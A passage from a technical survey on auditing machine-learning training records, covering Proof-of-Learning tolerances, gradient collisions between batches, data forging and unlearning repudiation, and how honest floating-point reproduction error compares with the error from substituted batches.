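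Jia and colleagues suggest setting δ to the average size of a few updates. This is loose for a one-step test, since a checkpoint that had not moved at all would be only one update away from the replay. But a loose limit helps honest trainers, who have to pass every check, and with 200 epochs and Q = 5 there are 1,000 checks. Even if an honest segment passes with probability 99.99% and the checks are independent, about one honest trainer in ten fails.

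### How error grows between checkpoints

Jia and colleagues prove that the entropy of a training run grows in proportion to the number of steps if each step adds independent noise from the same distribution. Entropy here measures how many different paths the run could take, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. The theorem does not cover how far apart the paths get, which depends on how later steps change existing differences.

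A simple model shows the possibilities. Suppose each step adds a new rounding error of at most r and multiplies the existing error by a factor a. After k steps the error is at most

r · (1 + a + a² + … + a^(k−1))

In the one-weight network from the first section, a = 1 − ηx². With x = 2 and η = 0.1, a is 0.6, so earlier errors fade. When a = 1, they add up. In regions where the loss curves downwards, a is greater than 1 and the errors grow exponentially. A real network has many directions with different values of a.

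These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose r = 0.0005, a segment has 20 steps, and a false batch on the first step shifts the weight by 0.005.

| Factor a | Largest honest error after 20 steps | Shift remaining after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.00125 | 0.0000003 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 1.1 | 0.0286 | 0.0306 |

An auditor who checks the first step by itself can set the limit at 0.0005 and is certain to catch the shift, which is ten times as large. If the auditor checks only the end of the segment, the limit must be at least as high as the value in the middle column to avoid ever rejecting an honest trainer. With a = 1, that limit is twice the shift, and the auditor accepts the false segment 99.4% of the time if each rounding error is equally likely to be +0.0005 or −0.0005. With a = 0.6, the shift has nearly disappeared by the end of the segment. With a = 1.1, it ends up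 slightly above the limit, so whether the auditor catches it depends on the rounding errors.

A segment test is weaker than a one-step test, partly because its distance limit has to be higher and the auditor never sees the states between checkpoints. Several false steps can also cancel each other out before the next checkpoint.

While testing their spot-check, which uses segments of 50 steps, Nguyen and colleagues saw it accept an incomplete segment. They scale the error so that 1 means the reported end is off by as much as the weights moved over the whole segment. In one fabricated run, the forger had stopped training 35 steps into a segment. The auditor happened to draw that segment, measured an error of 0.58 against a limit of 0.65, and accepted it although its last 15 steps were missing.

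### Why nobody can prove that a limit is safe

Fang and colleagues examined whether a better choice of limit could make the test secure. They proved that for any desired rate of accepting honest steps, there is a smallest limit that achieves it. If the distribution of false updates is known, there is also a largest limit that keeps the rate of accepting them below a chosen value. If that largest limit is lower than the smallest limit for honest steps, no limit meets both requirements.

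These proofs show that the limits exist but don't give their values. To compute a limit, the auditor would need an accurate model of the noise, which varies with the hardware, software, current weights and hyperparameters. Nobody has such a model. Without it, a limit loose enough to allow for the noise in honest training also lets some invalid records pass, and nobody can formally prove or disprove that a well-chosen limit would be robust.

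The original protocol with its fixed limit is a different matter, because the spoofs published by 2022 exploited limits that stayed the same whatever the size of the update. Fang and colleagues propose a limit that scales with the update. If g is the reported update and g′ the replayed one, the auditor accepts only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

This also bounds the angle between the two updates. With α = 1, it stopped all the attacks Fang and colleagues tried, though they don't claim that it is optimal. Shorter segments (smaller k) also help. An earlier spoof by Zhang and colleagues worked on CIFAR-100 with k = 100 and a limit of 0.1, but failed when Fang and colleagues reduced k to 10 and the limit to 0.01. The auditor, not the trainer, should therefore choose k.

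The method of choosing segments also needs to change. Checking a subset of updates is as good as checking all of them only if the subset contains an invalid update whenever the record does. Choosing the largest updates doesn't guarantee this, because the trainer's own settings influence which updates are largest. Jia and colleagues had already noted the problem and suggested a larger Q, some randomly chosen segments, and periodic tests of the model's accuracy. Several later audit protocols are based on random choice. Fang and colleagues also recommend commitments, especially to the dataset. The trainer can commit to the order of the data as well, before training starts.

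### A second route to the same weights

Even with a perfect distance limit, a thief who knows the final weights might construct a different valid sequence of steps that ends at the same weights. The record can prove ownership only if constructing such a sequence takes at least as much computation as honest training.

Jia and colleagues considered a thief who works backwards from the final weights. Each backward step requires solving an equation that contains the gradient, so it takes at least as much computation as a forward step. In their experiments it took far more, and the thief did not reach weights that passed the test for a random start. Their general claim about the computation required is a conjecture, and it covers only numerical methods of this kind.

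Fang and colleagues trace the difficulty to an open problem in learning theory. The loss of a deep network has many minima, and nobody knows whether someone who has one of them can find a valid path to it with little compute. Ordinary retraining doesn't lead to the same minimum, since independently trained models end up a distance of 71.5 apart. Fang and colleagues found no practical attack of this kind but have not proved that none exists.

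### Work done and batches used

If an auditor only needs to check that the trainer did the claimed amount of work, a different valid training history is acceptable as long as producing it took that much computation. Jia and colleagues call a record produced by redoing the full computation of training an "honest spoof" and consider it compatible with their security goal. They also think it likely that several training paths pass through the same weights.

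Whether a particular batch was used is a stricter question, and a second valid history makes the answer unreliable, however much computation that history took to produce. A trainer could complete a full run on data they want to hide and record other data in its place. They would have spent at least as much computation as an honest trainer, so their record would not be a dishonest spoof under the 2021 definition, even if every batch in it were false.

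The safeguards also fit the first question better. An update from a substituted batch is usually of ordinary size, so an auditor who ranks updates by size has no particular reason to check it. With α = 1, the scaled limit accepts two updates of equal length if the angle between them is less than 60 degrees, so an update from a different batch could easily pass. Reducing α to 0.1 narrows the angle to about 6 degrees, but an auditor can use that limit only if honest replays agree that closely.

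*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* nevertheless uses Proof-of-Learning to check the stricter claim that a developer trained on the trust's data and nothing else. It notes that the starting weights must not come from earlier training on private data, and that no method of choosing segments has a formal security guarantee. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) makes the more basic objection that a distance reduces all the weights to a single number, so several different checkpoints may fall within the limit. The batches may also be interchangeable. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) calls this forgeability, which means that examples from one dataset can replace examples from another while the updates stay identical or almost identical.

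## Whether two different batches can produce exactly the same update

An auditor who replays a training step cannot distinguish two batches if their average gradients are exactly equal at the current weights. Whether such a pair exists depends on the network and on what the trainer may claim as a batch. A trainer who can claim arbitrary numbers has more freedom than one who must claim valid images, or images from a known dataset.

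Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, studied collisions in fully connected networks that sort inputs into classes. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a number (the bias) for each unit, and applies a simple activation function. The network outputs a probability for each class. The labels are one-hot, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class.

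### A batch of one example

Proposition 1 covers batches of a single example. If two examples with one-hot labels have equal gradients, they are the same example, even if the inputs can be any real numbers.

The proof works by recovering the example from its gradient. Let δ be the rate at which the loss rises with the value of one first-layer unit before its activation function. The slope of the loss is δ in the unit's bias and x · δ in the weight that connects input x to the unit, so dividing the second by the first gives x. If the bias has slope 0.5 and two weights have slopes 0.1 and 0.4, the inputs were 0.2 and 0.8. Two examples with the same gradient therefore have the same inputs, and so the same predictions. The bias slopes in the last layer are the predictions minus the label, so the labels have to match too.

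The two examples in the first section could produce the same update because their one-weight network has no bias. If it had a bias starting at 0, the slope for that bias would have been 1 for one example and 2 for the other, so the updates would have differed. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) notes that in linear regression with a bias, no two different examples produce exactly the same nonzero gradient.

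The proof of Proposition 1 relies on the unstated assumption that at least one first-layer unit has a nonzero error. This can fail with the common ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. If an example makes every unit in the first layer negative, the first-layer gradient is zero and the later layers receive only zeros. Any other example with the same label that also makes every unit negative then has exactly the same gradient. This should be rare in a wide layer, and it cannot happen in a network without hidden layers, where the errors are the predictions minus the label and are never all zero.

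### Larger batches of arbitrary numbers

In a larger batch the auditor sees only the average gradient, so changes to different examples can cancel out. Let d be the number of inputs per example, b the batch size, and d₁ the number of units in the first layer. According to Proposition 2, infinitely many other real-valued batches have the same gradient if

d · b > d₁ · (d + b)

The proof keeps the labels and adds a shift to each example. The shifts have to meet two requirements:

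- They leave the value of every first-layer unit unchanged for every example. Everything further along in the network, including the errors, then stays the same. This takes d₁ · b equations.
- Weighted by the examples' first-layer errors, they add up to zero, so the gradient of the first-layer weights stays the same. This takes d₁ · d equations.

There are d · b unknowns, one for each input of each example. The equations are linear with zero on the right-hand side. If there are more unknowns than equations, some nonzero set of shifts therefore solves them all, as does any multiple of it.

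MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. A batch of 32 images has 32 × 784 = 25,088 unknowns. The condition holds with 8 units in the first layer, which give 8 × 816 = 6,528 equations, but fails with 100 units, which give 81,600.

The condition is equivalent to d₁ < db/(d + b). The right-hand side is always smaller than both d and b, so the first layer must have fewer units than both the input dimension d and the batch size b. For MNIST with batches of 32, the limit is 30 units. Larger batches raise the limit, and a layer of 100 units meets the condition when the batch has at least 115 images.

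The count is slightly too strict, because d₁² of the equations follow from the others. Without them, at least (d − d₁)(b − d₁) free dimensions remain, so a first layer narrower than both the input and the batch is enough to guarantee collisions. A wider layer doesn't rule them out, since the proof considers only shifts that leave the first layer's values unchanged. Still, Proposition 2 doesn't cover many ordinary networks. The fully connected network that Suliman and colleagues used in their experiments has 100 hidden units and, judging by its 1,601 parameters, 14 inputs, so it fails the condition at every batch size.

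Proposition 3 covers multi-class logistic regression, which is a network with a single weight matrix and no hidden layer. If the batch size b is larger than the rank of the gradient matrix (its number of linearly independent columns), infinitely many other batches produce the same gradient. Each example's errors sum to zero across the classes, so the rank is at most 9 for MNIST's ten classes, and any batch of ten or more images meets this condition.

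In the proof, the gradient is the product of a table of inputs and a table of errors, divided by b. If b exceeds the rank, infinitely many pairs of tables have the same product. Subtracting the required errors from the predictions then gives the labels. The alternative batches can therefore differ from the original in both inputs and labels, but their labels may be fractions or negative numbers.

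### Valid pixels and labels

An auditor can reject a claimed batch that contains impossible values. A pixel in an ordinary image has one of 256 brightness levels, and a one-hot label for ten classes has ten possible values. Suliman and colleagues constructed batches that match the original gradients to about 10⁻⁷, but Propositions 2 and 3 don't guarantee that any of the infinitely many solutions has valid pixels and labels. Rounding a solution to the nearest valid values would generally break the match. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding a valid solution may be computationally infeasible, even for logistic regression.

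They also searched exhaustively in small cases with four pixels and three classes. They drew a batch at random and compared its gradient with that of every other possible batch, using logistic regression and a network with ten hidden units. They completed this search for 14 combinations of batch size and number of brightness levels, the largest with 7.6 million batches, and never found a match.

This is limited evidence for the conjecture. A network with ten hidden units and four inputs cannot meet the condition of Proposition 2. For logistic regression with three classes, Proposition 3 guarantees real-valued collisions only in batches of three or more, which leaves four of the 14 combinations.

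For a small enough network, counting proves that valid collisions exist. The MNIST network with 8 hidden units has 6,370 weights and biases, so at 32 bits each, the result of a step takes up 203,840 bits. Specifying a batch of 33 labelled images, ignoring their order, takes about 206,960 bits. There are therefore far more valid batches than possible results, so some different batches must produce exactly the same weights and biases.

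The same is true of the hash functions used for commitments, which map long inputs to short values and so must have collisions. People trust those functions because cryptographers have tried for years to find collisions and failed. The conjecture about gradients dates from 2024 and has had much less scrutiny. However, nearly all the batches in the count consist of images that look like random noise, and an auditor who saw them would be unlikely to believe the trainer had used them.

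Two batches with different gradients can still produce the same stored weights because of rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, the closest values to 1 are about 0.996 and 1.008. If one batch would move a weight from 1 to 1.001 and another would move it to 0.999, the computer rounds both results to 1. Trainers who use such formats usually keep a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, and an auditor should compare that copy.

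### Batches from a fixed dataset

A trainer who must choose the claimed examples from a fixed dataset has much less freedom, but two different batches can still produce the same update. Suppose a network has two weights and four examples have the gradients (3, 0), (0, 3), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The first two gradients average to (1.5, 1.5), and so do the last two.

Two different batches of the same size can have the same average gradient only if the examples' gradients are linearly dependent, meaning that at least one is a weighted sum of the others. The gradients can be independent only if the model has at least as many parameters as there are examples. The small image classifier LeNet just meets that requirement on MNIST, with 61,706 parameters for 60,000 training images. Dependent gradients don't guarantee that two batches match, because the dependence may involve coefficients, such as √2,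 that no pair of batches can produce.

In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues first tried to prove that different batches cannot produce the same update at particular training steps. They give conditions that an auditor can check efficiently on a concrete checkpoint. If the conditions hold, no other set of samples leads to that step. The conditions held at every checkpoint sampled in the experiments. According to Suliman and colleagues, the guarantee covers only replacements from the finite dataset. They also say the models tested included LeNet on MNIST and VGGmini, a classifier with 5.7 million parameters, on CIFAR-10.

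Earlier studies had classified the same kind of checkpoint as forgeable. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* attributes the disagreement to definitions. The earlier studies accepted almost equal updates, whereas Baluta and colleagues require exact equality. They also found that small errors grow during training until the final models differ noticeably, so the distinction matters in practice.

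In the notice for a talk on the work, Baluta presents the test as a way for courts to settle copyright disputes over training data "beyond reasonable doubt". The test alone does not meet that standard. The auditor also has to know that the dataset is complete and that the trainer did not add examples later to make a false batch fit. The auditor must also insist on zero error, which Suliman and colleagues consider unrealistic when the original hardware is unavailable. If a dataset contains the same passage twice, once from a licensed source and once from a pirated copy, the two have identical gradients, so nobody can tell from the update which one the trainer used.

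### How many examples come close

Dixit and colleagues bound the volume, in the space of possible examples, of those that could substitute for a given training example. They call this set the forging set and define it as all examples whose gradients are within a distance ε of the original gradient. With plain SGD and a batch of one, substituting such an example changes the new weights by a distance of at most ηε, where η is the learning rate.

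In linear regression without a bias, the exact matches for a nonzero gradient form curves. Each matching input is a multiple of the original input, paired with a label that makes up the difference. There are infinitely many matches, but curves have no volume. When ε is positive, the curves widen into a thin region around the original direction. If ε is 1% of the gradient's length, for example, the input has to lie within 0.6 degrees of the line through the original input. Among inputs of length at most R and labels between −R and R, the forging set takes up at most a fraction

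d/(d − 1) · ε/R²

of the volume. For sufficiently small ε, a second bound shrinks in proportion to ε to the power d, because a narrow cone fills very little of a high-dimensional space.

Dixit and colleagues prove bounds with the same powers of ε for networks with one hidden ReLU layer, multiplied by the number of possible combinations of active units. With 784 inputs and 100 hidden units, this factor is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The first bound then exceeds 100% for any realistic ε, so only the second can be informative.

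Their general theorem has three assumptions:

- Smoothness: the loss has continuous second derivatives in the parameters and the data together.
- Steady variation: the matrix that describes how the gradient changes with the data does not itself change too abruptly. Its rate of change is at most L.
- Sensitivity: within the region considered, moving the data changes the gradient at a rate of at least γ in all but r of the d independent directions, where r is less than d.

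The volume of the forging set is then at most a constant times ε^((d−r)/2). With d = 784 and r = 2, the exponent is 391, so halving ε divides the bound by 2³⁹¹. But the constant is so large that, for these values, the bound drops below the volume of the whole region only when ε is less than about 0.00007 · γ²/L. This is more than 3,000 times smaller than the limit of γ²/(4L) in the theorem's conditions. A second version of the theorem allows the smoothness assumption to fail on a set of zero volume, so it covers some activation functions with kinks.

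The theorem extends to a batch of B examples of which the trainer replaces m, and the bound then grows as B^((md−r)/2). With ε fixed and a large enough batch, averaging would shrink one example's effect so much that any single replacement in a bounded region would pass. If the trainer replaces the whole batch, m = B. When the replaced examples contain more numbers than the network has parameters, the gradient cannot respond to every change in them. For 32 MNIST images and the network with 8 hidden units, the gradient is locally insensitive to changes in at least 25,088 − 6,370 = 18,718 directions, which fits with the infinitely many collisions in Proposition 2.

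Dixit and colleagues conclude that a trainer would need highly atypical examples to forge an update, and that an auditor could identify these with statistical tests on the claimed batches. The volume bounds support only the narrower conclusion that an example drawn at random is unlikely to match. A trainer chooses the claimed examples deliberately, and a set of tiny volume can still contain natural-looking ones. There are also only finitely many valid images, so together they have zero volume, and the size of the forging set does not determine how many of them it contains.

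### Transformers, tokens and Adam

| Result | Network | Claimed examples | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | Fully connected | One example, real inputs, one-hot label | No collision if some first-layer error is nonzero |
| Proposition 2 | Fully connected, narrow first layer | Real inputs, original labels | Infinitely many collisions |
| Proposition 3 | No hidden layer | Real inputs and labels | Infinitely many collisions |
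| Baluta and colleagues | Experiments on image classifiers | Samples from the dataset | No collision at checkpoints that meet the conditions |
| Dixit and colleagues | Any that meets the three assumptions | Continuous data | Small forging set when ε is very small |

Propositions 1 to 3 do not cover transformers, the networks behind current language models. The general theorem of Dixit and colleagues could apply to a transformer with continuous inputs, but someone would have to show that the transformer meets the sensitivity assumption. Dixit and colleagues verify this assumption for linear regression, but say that r may be difficult to control in general. The argument from linear independence works for any architecture, but checking linear independence directly requires the gradient of every example in the dataset at the given checkpoint. For a language model that sees most of its data only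 once, checking one step this way would take about as much computation as the entire training run.

Text consists of discrete tokens, so volume bounds don't show which texts match. Counting possible batches doesn't settle the question either. One step of OPEN-1B takes in 4,718,592 tokens, which is about 80 million bits with a vocabulary of 131,072, the size of Falcon3-1B's. By comparison, 1.61 billion weights at 16 bits each take up nearly 26 billion bits. There are far fewer possible batches than possible results, so there need not be two batches that produce the same update.

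In models that keep the input embedding matrix separate from the output head, the matrix limits which batches can produce the same update. Each token has its own row, and a row has a nonzero gradient only if its token occurs in the batch. Barring exact cancellation, two batches that produce the same update must therefore contain the same set of distinct tokens, though possibly in a different order and in different numbers. An auditor who compares only the last layers, as in Proof-of-Training-Steps, does not have this evidence.

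The theorems concern gradients or plain SGD, but parts of them also apply to Adam. Equal gradients still produce equal updates if both updates start with the same optimizer state, so Propositions 2 and 3 also give collisions under Adam. Proofs that collisions are impossible still hold if the auditor compares the running average of the gradients as well as the weights. The new average is a fixed mixture of the old average and the current gradient, so in exact arithmetic equal new averages mean equal gradients when the old averages are the same. Comparing only the weights is not enough, because two different gradients can change a weight by the same amount under Adam.

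Gradient clipping creates additional collisions under both methods. If two batches' gradients point in the same direction and both exceed the maximum length, clipping makes the gradients identical, so the auditor finds the same weights and optimizer memory for either batch.

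## How close substituted batches come to honest recomputation error

If the auditor allows a tolerance, a trainer who substitutes a batch only has to make the substitution error about as small as the reproduction error, which is the difference between honest executions of the same step. Researchers have disagreed about whether ordinary training data can produce an error that small, partly because the first papers on the question measured only the substitution error.

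The dispute began with machine unlearning, the removal of particular examples' influence from a trained model, for instance after someone asks for their personal data to be deleted. The surest method is to retrain without those examples, but this takes a lot of compute. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues consider an owner who leaves the model unchanged and edits the training log so that the deleted example no longer appears in any batch. This owner has an easier task than the thief in Proof-of-Learning, because they already have every checkpoint and need false batches only for the steps that used the example.

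### The large-batch theorem

Thudi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, suitable false batches almost certainly exist once batches are large enough, because averages of many random draws lie close to the expected value. Let s be the spread of the gradients of single examples (s² is the variance summed over all weights). The average gradient of b independent examples is typically s/√b from the expected gradient. The gradients of two independent batches therefore typically differ by s√(2/b), and the weights they produce differ by ηs√(2/b), where η is the learning rate.

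The theorem assumes that:

- the update for a batch is the average of the updates for its examples, as in plain SGD;
- the examples in the true dataset and in the replacement dataset are independent draws from the same distribution;
- the replacement dataset contains n batches of b examples each;
- there are at most α possible training runs on the true dataset, none longer than m steps.

Let σ² be the largest variance, again summed over all weights, of a single-example update at any weights that the runs reach. By Chebyshev's inequality, the update from a batch is at least ε away from its expected value with probability at most q = σ²/(bε²). If the updates from two batches are both within ε of the expected value, they are within 2ε of each other. With probability at least

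((1 − q)(1 − qⁿ))^(mα)

the second dataset therefore has a replacement within 2ε for every batch in every run. As b grows, q approaches 0 and this probability approaches 1.

Another theorem covers a trainer who can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new examples. For any positive ε, almost any dataset can be enlarged so that a second dataset, sharing no examples with the enlarged one, can replace it to within ε. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a log of checkpoints and batches cannot by itself prove which data trained a model.

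The assumption that both batches come from the same distribution fails in many of the cases that worry auditors. If the trainer used poisoned examples but claims clean ones, the expected gradients usually differ. As the batches grow, each average gradient gets closer to its own expected value, so the substitution becomes easier to detect.

The theorem also doesn't show that realistic batches are large enough. If s = 1 and η = 0.01, the batch size b has to be 2 trillion for a typical distance of 10⁻⁸, which is roughly the reproduction error of a small network. MNIST, by comparison, has 60,000 training images. An auditor can also fix the batch size in the recipe so that the trainer cannot choose b. This is worth doing because *zkUnlearner* (2025), a framework for proving that an owner has removed data, defines forgery in a way that allows the replacement batch to differ in size from the original.

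Both theorems need a positive ε. Thudi and colleagues assume that no auditor can insist on ε = 0 because floating-point arithmetic has limited precision, but they don't specify how large ε should be. In their experiments with LeNet on MNIST (η = 0.01), they searched the remaining training data for replacement batches. The substitution error was below 10⁻⁴, and about 10⁻⁶ for batches of 1,000. Larger batches reduced the error by orders of magnitude, while a more thorough search helped only slightly. They did not compare these errors with hardware noise.

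### Denying that a record was used

A membership inference test uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a particular record was in its training data. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri argue that a model's owner can answer even a correct accusation with a training log that omits the record, which they call a proof of repudiation. The accuser has the burden of proof in court, so in their view the owner only has to show that training without the record could plausibly have produced the model.

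They report valid repudiations for at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. But their standard of validity differs from a replay test. They trained a second model on the replacement batches, then checked whether its final weights were close to the original's and whether membership tests gave the same answers for both models. They also square each distance and divide it by the number of weights, so their distances are on a different scale from ε. For LeNet, a distance of 0.01 becomes 1.6 × 10⁻⁹.

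Two runs can end close together even if the individual steps would fail an audit. Dixit and colleagues prove this for losses that are strongly convex (bowl-shaped) around the training path. If the learning rate is small enough and the replacement's gradient stays close to the original's, the final weights differ by less than the gradients did at the first replaced step. The replacement example may look nothing like the original. The losses of deep networks are not strongly convex overall.

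An auditor who replays the altered steps from the original checkpoints still sees the full substitution error at each step. If the owner instead hands over the second model's checkpoints, every step replays correctly, but the run ends at weights slightly different from the disputed model's, and the auditor can measure that difference too.

Kong and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. The replacement dataset is smaller than the original, so an auditor who knows the original's exact size can reject the log for that reason alone. The method also fails for unusual records. In logistic regression, the gradient of one example is a multiple of its input vector. If all the other inputs lie in a subspace and the disputed one lies outside it, no other example can have the same gradient as the disputed one. The gradients differ by at least the disputed example's prediction error times its input's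 distance from the subspace. An auditor therefore has the best chance of proving that a record was used when it is unlike the rest.

Counting how often each example appears in the log would not expose the owner, because Kong and colleagues found that the examples in their replacement batches were at least as evenly distributed as in ordinary training. The tests for atypical data that Dixit and colleagues suggest probably would not help either, since the replacements were real images from the same dataset.

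### How far apart honest executions are

In floating-point arithmetic, the order of additions affects the result. With 32-bit numbers (float32), 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000, because representable numbers of that size are 8 apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the computer subtracts first and then adds 1, the result is 1.

A gradient is a sum of many terms, and training software does not always add them in the same order. Machine-learning frameworks often time several routines for the graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, just before an operation and use the fastest. Different kernels combine partial sums in different orders, and the choice of kernel can depend on the network, the shape of the input, the GPU, and the other programs running at the time. Frameworks offer a deterministic mode that turns this selection off and fixes the order on a given machine, but another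 type of GPU may use a different algorithm.

Suliman and colleagues measured the resulting errors on four networks with 1,601 to 5.7 million parameters: a fully connected network for tabular data, the image classifiers LeNet and VGGmini, and a small transformer for film reviews. The learning rate was always 0.01. They loaded each checkpoint, repeated the one step that followed, and measured how far the result was from the next checkpoint. They did this ten times and kept the largest distance.

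With float32 on a single GPU, LeNet's largest error was about 10⁻⁸. The transformer had the largest error of the four networks, up to 10⁻⁶ with batches of 50. Varying the batch size between 50 and 2,000 changed the errors by a factor of ten at most. Larger networks did not consistently have larger errors, since the transformer's error exceeded VGGmini's even though VGGmini has almost nine times as many parameters.

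Mixed precision, in which part of the arithmetic uses 16-bit numbers, increased the errors considerably. The errors were largest with bfloat16, which stores 7 bits of a number's fraction, compared with 10 in float16.

| Network | Parameters | Largest error, float16 | Largest error, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 1,601 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| LeNet | 61,706 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
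| Transformer | 657,758 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | no figure |
| VGGmini | 5,742,986 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Dividing an error by η = 0.01 converts it into a difference between gradients. For LeNet, honest executions can differ as much as if their gradients were 0.0066 apart in bfloat16, or 0.000001 apart in float32.

Suliman and colleagues also repeated LeNet's steps on a different GPU, using an RTX 4090 (a consumer card) and a Tesla V100 (an older data-centre card). The errors for float32 and batches of 100 were as follows.

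| Setting | Same type of GPU | The other type |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic kernel selection | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic mode | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

Deterministic mode removed the error on the same hardware but made it larger across the two GPUs. Suliman and colleagues do not try to explain the sizes of individual errors, because NVIDIA's GPU software is closed. For scale, if all of LeNet's 61,706 weights were about 0.05 in size and each differed in its last bit, the distance would be 9 × 10⁻⁷. An error of 10⁻⁶ therefore corresponds to a last-bit difference in practically every weight, and an error of 10⁻⁸ to a difference in about seven of them.

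### Replacing a whole batch

Suliman and colleagues then ran the published search methods, including Thudi and colleagues', on the same kinds of training runs. When the methods had to replace every example in a batch, the substitution error was at least 10,000 times larger than the largest reproduction error in both float32 and float16, and about 100 times larger in bfloat16. An auditor who had measured the reproduction error in advance would have caught all of these substitutions.

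These ratios are probably rough. Replacing a batch should change the update by a similar amount in either 16-bit format, but for VGGmini the ratios imply a change of 0.06 in bfloat16 (100 times its largest error) and 0.74 in float16 (10,000 times its largest error). A change of 0.74 would require average gradients more than 70 apart. The float16 ratio may be closer to 1,000 for this network, which would still be more than enough to detect a substituted batch.

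The results are harder to reconcile with those of Thudi and colleagues. For LeNet in float32, a distance four orders of magnitude above 10⁻⁸ is 10⁻⁴, but they reported about 10⁻⁶ for the same network, dataset and learning rate, with batches of 1,000. By the formula ηs√(2/b), two random batches of that size would be 10⁻⁶ apart only if the spread s were about 0.002. A distance of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a spread of 0.22, which seems more realistic for a network that is still learning. If the lower figure were right, an auditor using a different GPU from the trainer's could miss the replacement of an entire batch, because the reproduction error between the two GPUs in deterministic mode is also 10⁻⁶.

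### Replacing a single example

Substitution error is much closer to reproduction error when the trainer has to hide only one example and can keep the rest of the batch. In float32 with batches of 2,000, Suliman and colleagues found substitution errors ten to nearly 100,000 times the reproduction error, depending on the example and the stage of training. In bfloat16 with batches of 100, some substitution errors were the same size as the reproduction error.

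Much of this variation comes from the model's loss on the hidden example. In a classifier, the gradient calculation starts from the output errors, the predicted probabilities minus the label. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the loss and the size of the error for that class are both 0.01. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is 2.3 and the error is 0.9, or 90 times as large. An example the network already classifies confidently and correctly therefore adds very little to the average gradient, and replacing it with another such example changes that gradient little. Visual similarity seems not to matter, since Suliman and colleagues found no correlation between the distance separating two images and the substitution error.

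One can bound the error for a single replacement under plain SGD. Let x̃ be the hidden example and x its replacement in a batch of b examples, so that Δg = [g(x̃) − g(x)]/b. If neither of the two gradients is longer than G, their difference is at most 2G long, and the substitution error η‖Δg‖ is at most

η · 2G / b

With η = 0.01, b = 2,000 and G = 0.05, this is 5 × 10⁻⁷. That is 50 times LeNet's float32 error on a single GPU, five times its error across GPUs with automatic kernel selection, and half its error across GPUs in deterministic mode. It is less than a hundredth of LeNet's largest bfloat16 error, 6.6 × 10⁻⁵. If the auditor sets ε to that bfloat16 error, the substitution can change the outcome only when rounding alone would have brought the distance to within 0.8% of ε.

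Examples with large gradients are harder to hide. The substitution error is at least η(‖g(x̃)‖ − ‖g(x)‖)/b. If the hidden example's gradient has length 5 and the replacement's has length 0.05, the error is at least 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the same η and b. This bound is well above every float32 error in the experiments, but below LeNet's largest error in bfloat16.

In the experiments on image classifiers, each example appears once per epoch. A trainer who wants to remove an example from the log has to replace it every time, including early in training, when its loss tends to be high. If the auditor replays all the steps, a single conspicuous replacement reveals that the log is false. A language model may see a text only once, which gives the auditor only one chance to catch the replacement. But the text is then new to the model, so its loss is less likely to be very low.

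A low-gradient example also has little influence on the model in that step, since it moves the weights by at most ηG/b. This partly reassures an auditor who is looking for a backdoor, although small shifts can accumulate over many steps. It doesn't help an auditor who needs to know whether the trainer used a private or copyrighted record at all.

The bound does not apply to Adam, whose steps do not shrink in proportion to the gradient. Measurements on networks of up to 5.7 million parameters also do not show how large either error is in a language model with billions. An auditor of such a model would need to measure the reproduction error for that model, optimizer and hardware.

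### Zero tolerance or a measured one

Baluta and colleagues require zero error. As Suliman and colleagues describe this position, the original seeds, software and hardware determine the whole computation, so any difference on replay suggests cheating. In the deterministic-mode measurements, repeating a step on the same type of GPU gave zero error, which supports this position and counts against the assumption of Thudi and colleagues that floating-point arithmetic rules out zero tolerance.

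Suliman and colleagues agree that zero tolerance may be necessary for high-stakes models, such as medical ones. They recommend that auditors without the original hardware measure the reproduction error and set ε no higher than that.

They also describe how an auditor could wrongly reject an honest trainer's claim because the two used different GPUs. The auditor measures an error of 10⁻⁸ for LeNet on an RTX 4090 and uses it as the tolerance, but the trainer used a V100. The replay differs from the reported weights by 10⁻⁷, or by 10⁻⁶ in deterministic mode, and both exceed the tolerance.

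Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ for everyone would protect this trainer but weaken the test for others. If a different trainer used an RTX 4090, the reproduction error would be at most 10⁻⁸, and a substitution error of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would pass. A separate tolerance for each pair of GPUs avoids this if the auditor can confirm which GPU the trainer used. The problem also goes away if both sides can agree on software that fixes the order of operations on every GPU.

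The rate of false rejections also depends on how many honest repetitions the auditor measures. If an auditor repeats an honest run ten times and sets ε at the largest error, an eleventh honest repetition that behaves like the first ten has a 1 in 11 chance of containing a larger error. An auditor who replays every step would then reject about 9% of honest trainers. Reducing that rate to 1% takes 99 repetitions, or an ε set some margin above the largest error.

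For whole-batch substitutions in float32, such a margin barely weakens the test. Even with ε at ten times the reproduction error, the substitution errors that Suliman and colleagues measured would be at least 1,000 times the tolerance. For a single low-loss example in bfloat16, there may be no workable tolerance, because an honest claim and a false one can give practically the same distance. Replay cannot settle such a case unless the trainer committed to the batch beforehand.

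## Proof-of-Training-Data: fixing the data and its order before training

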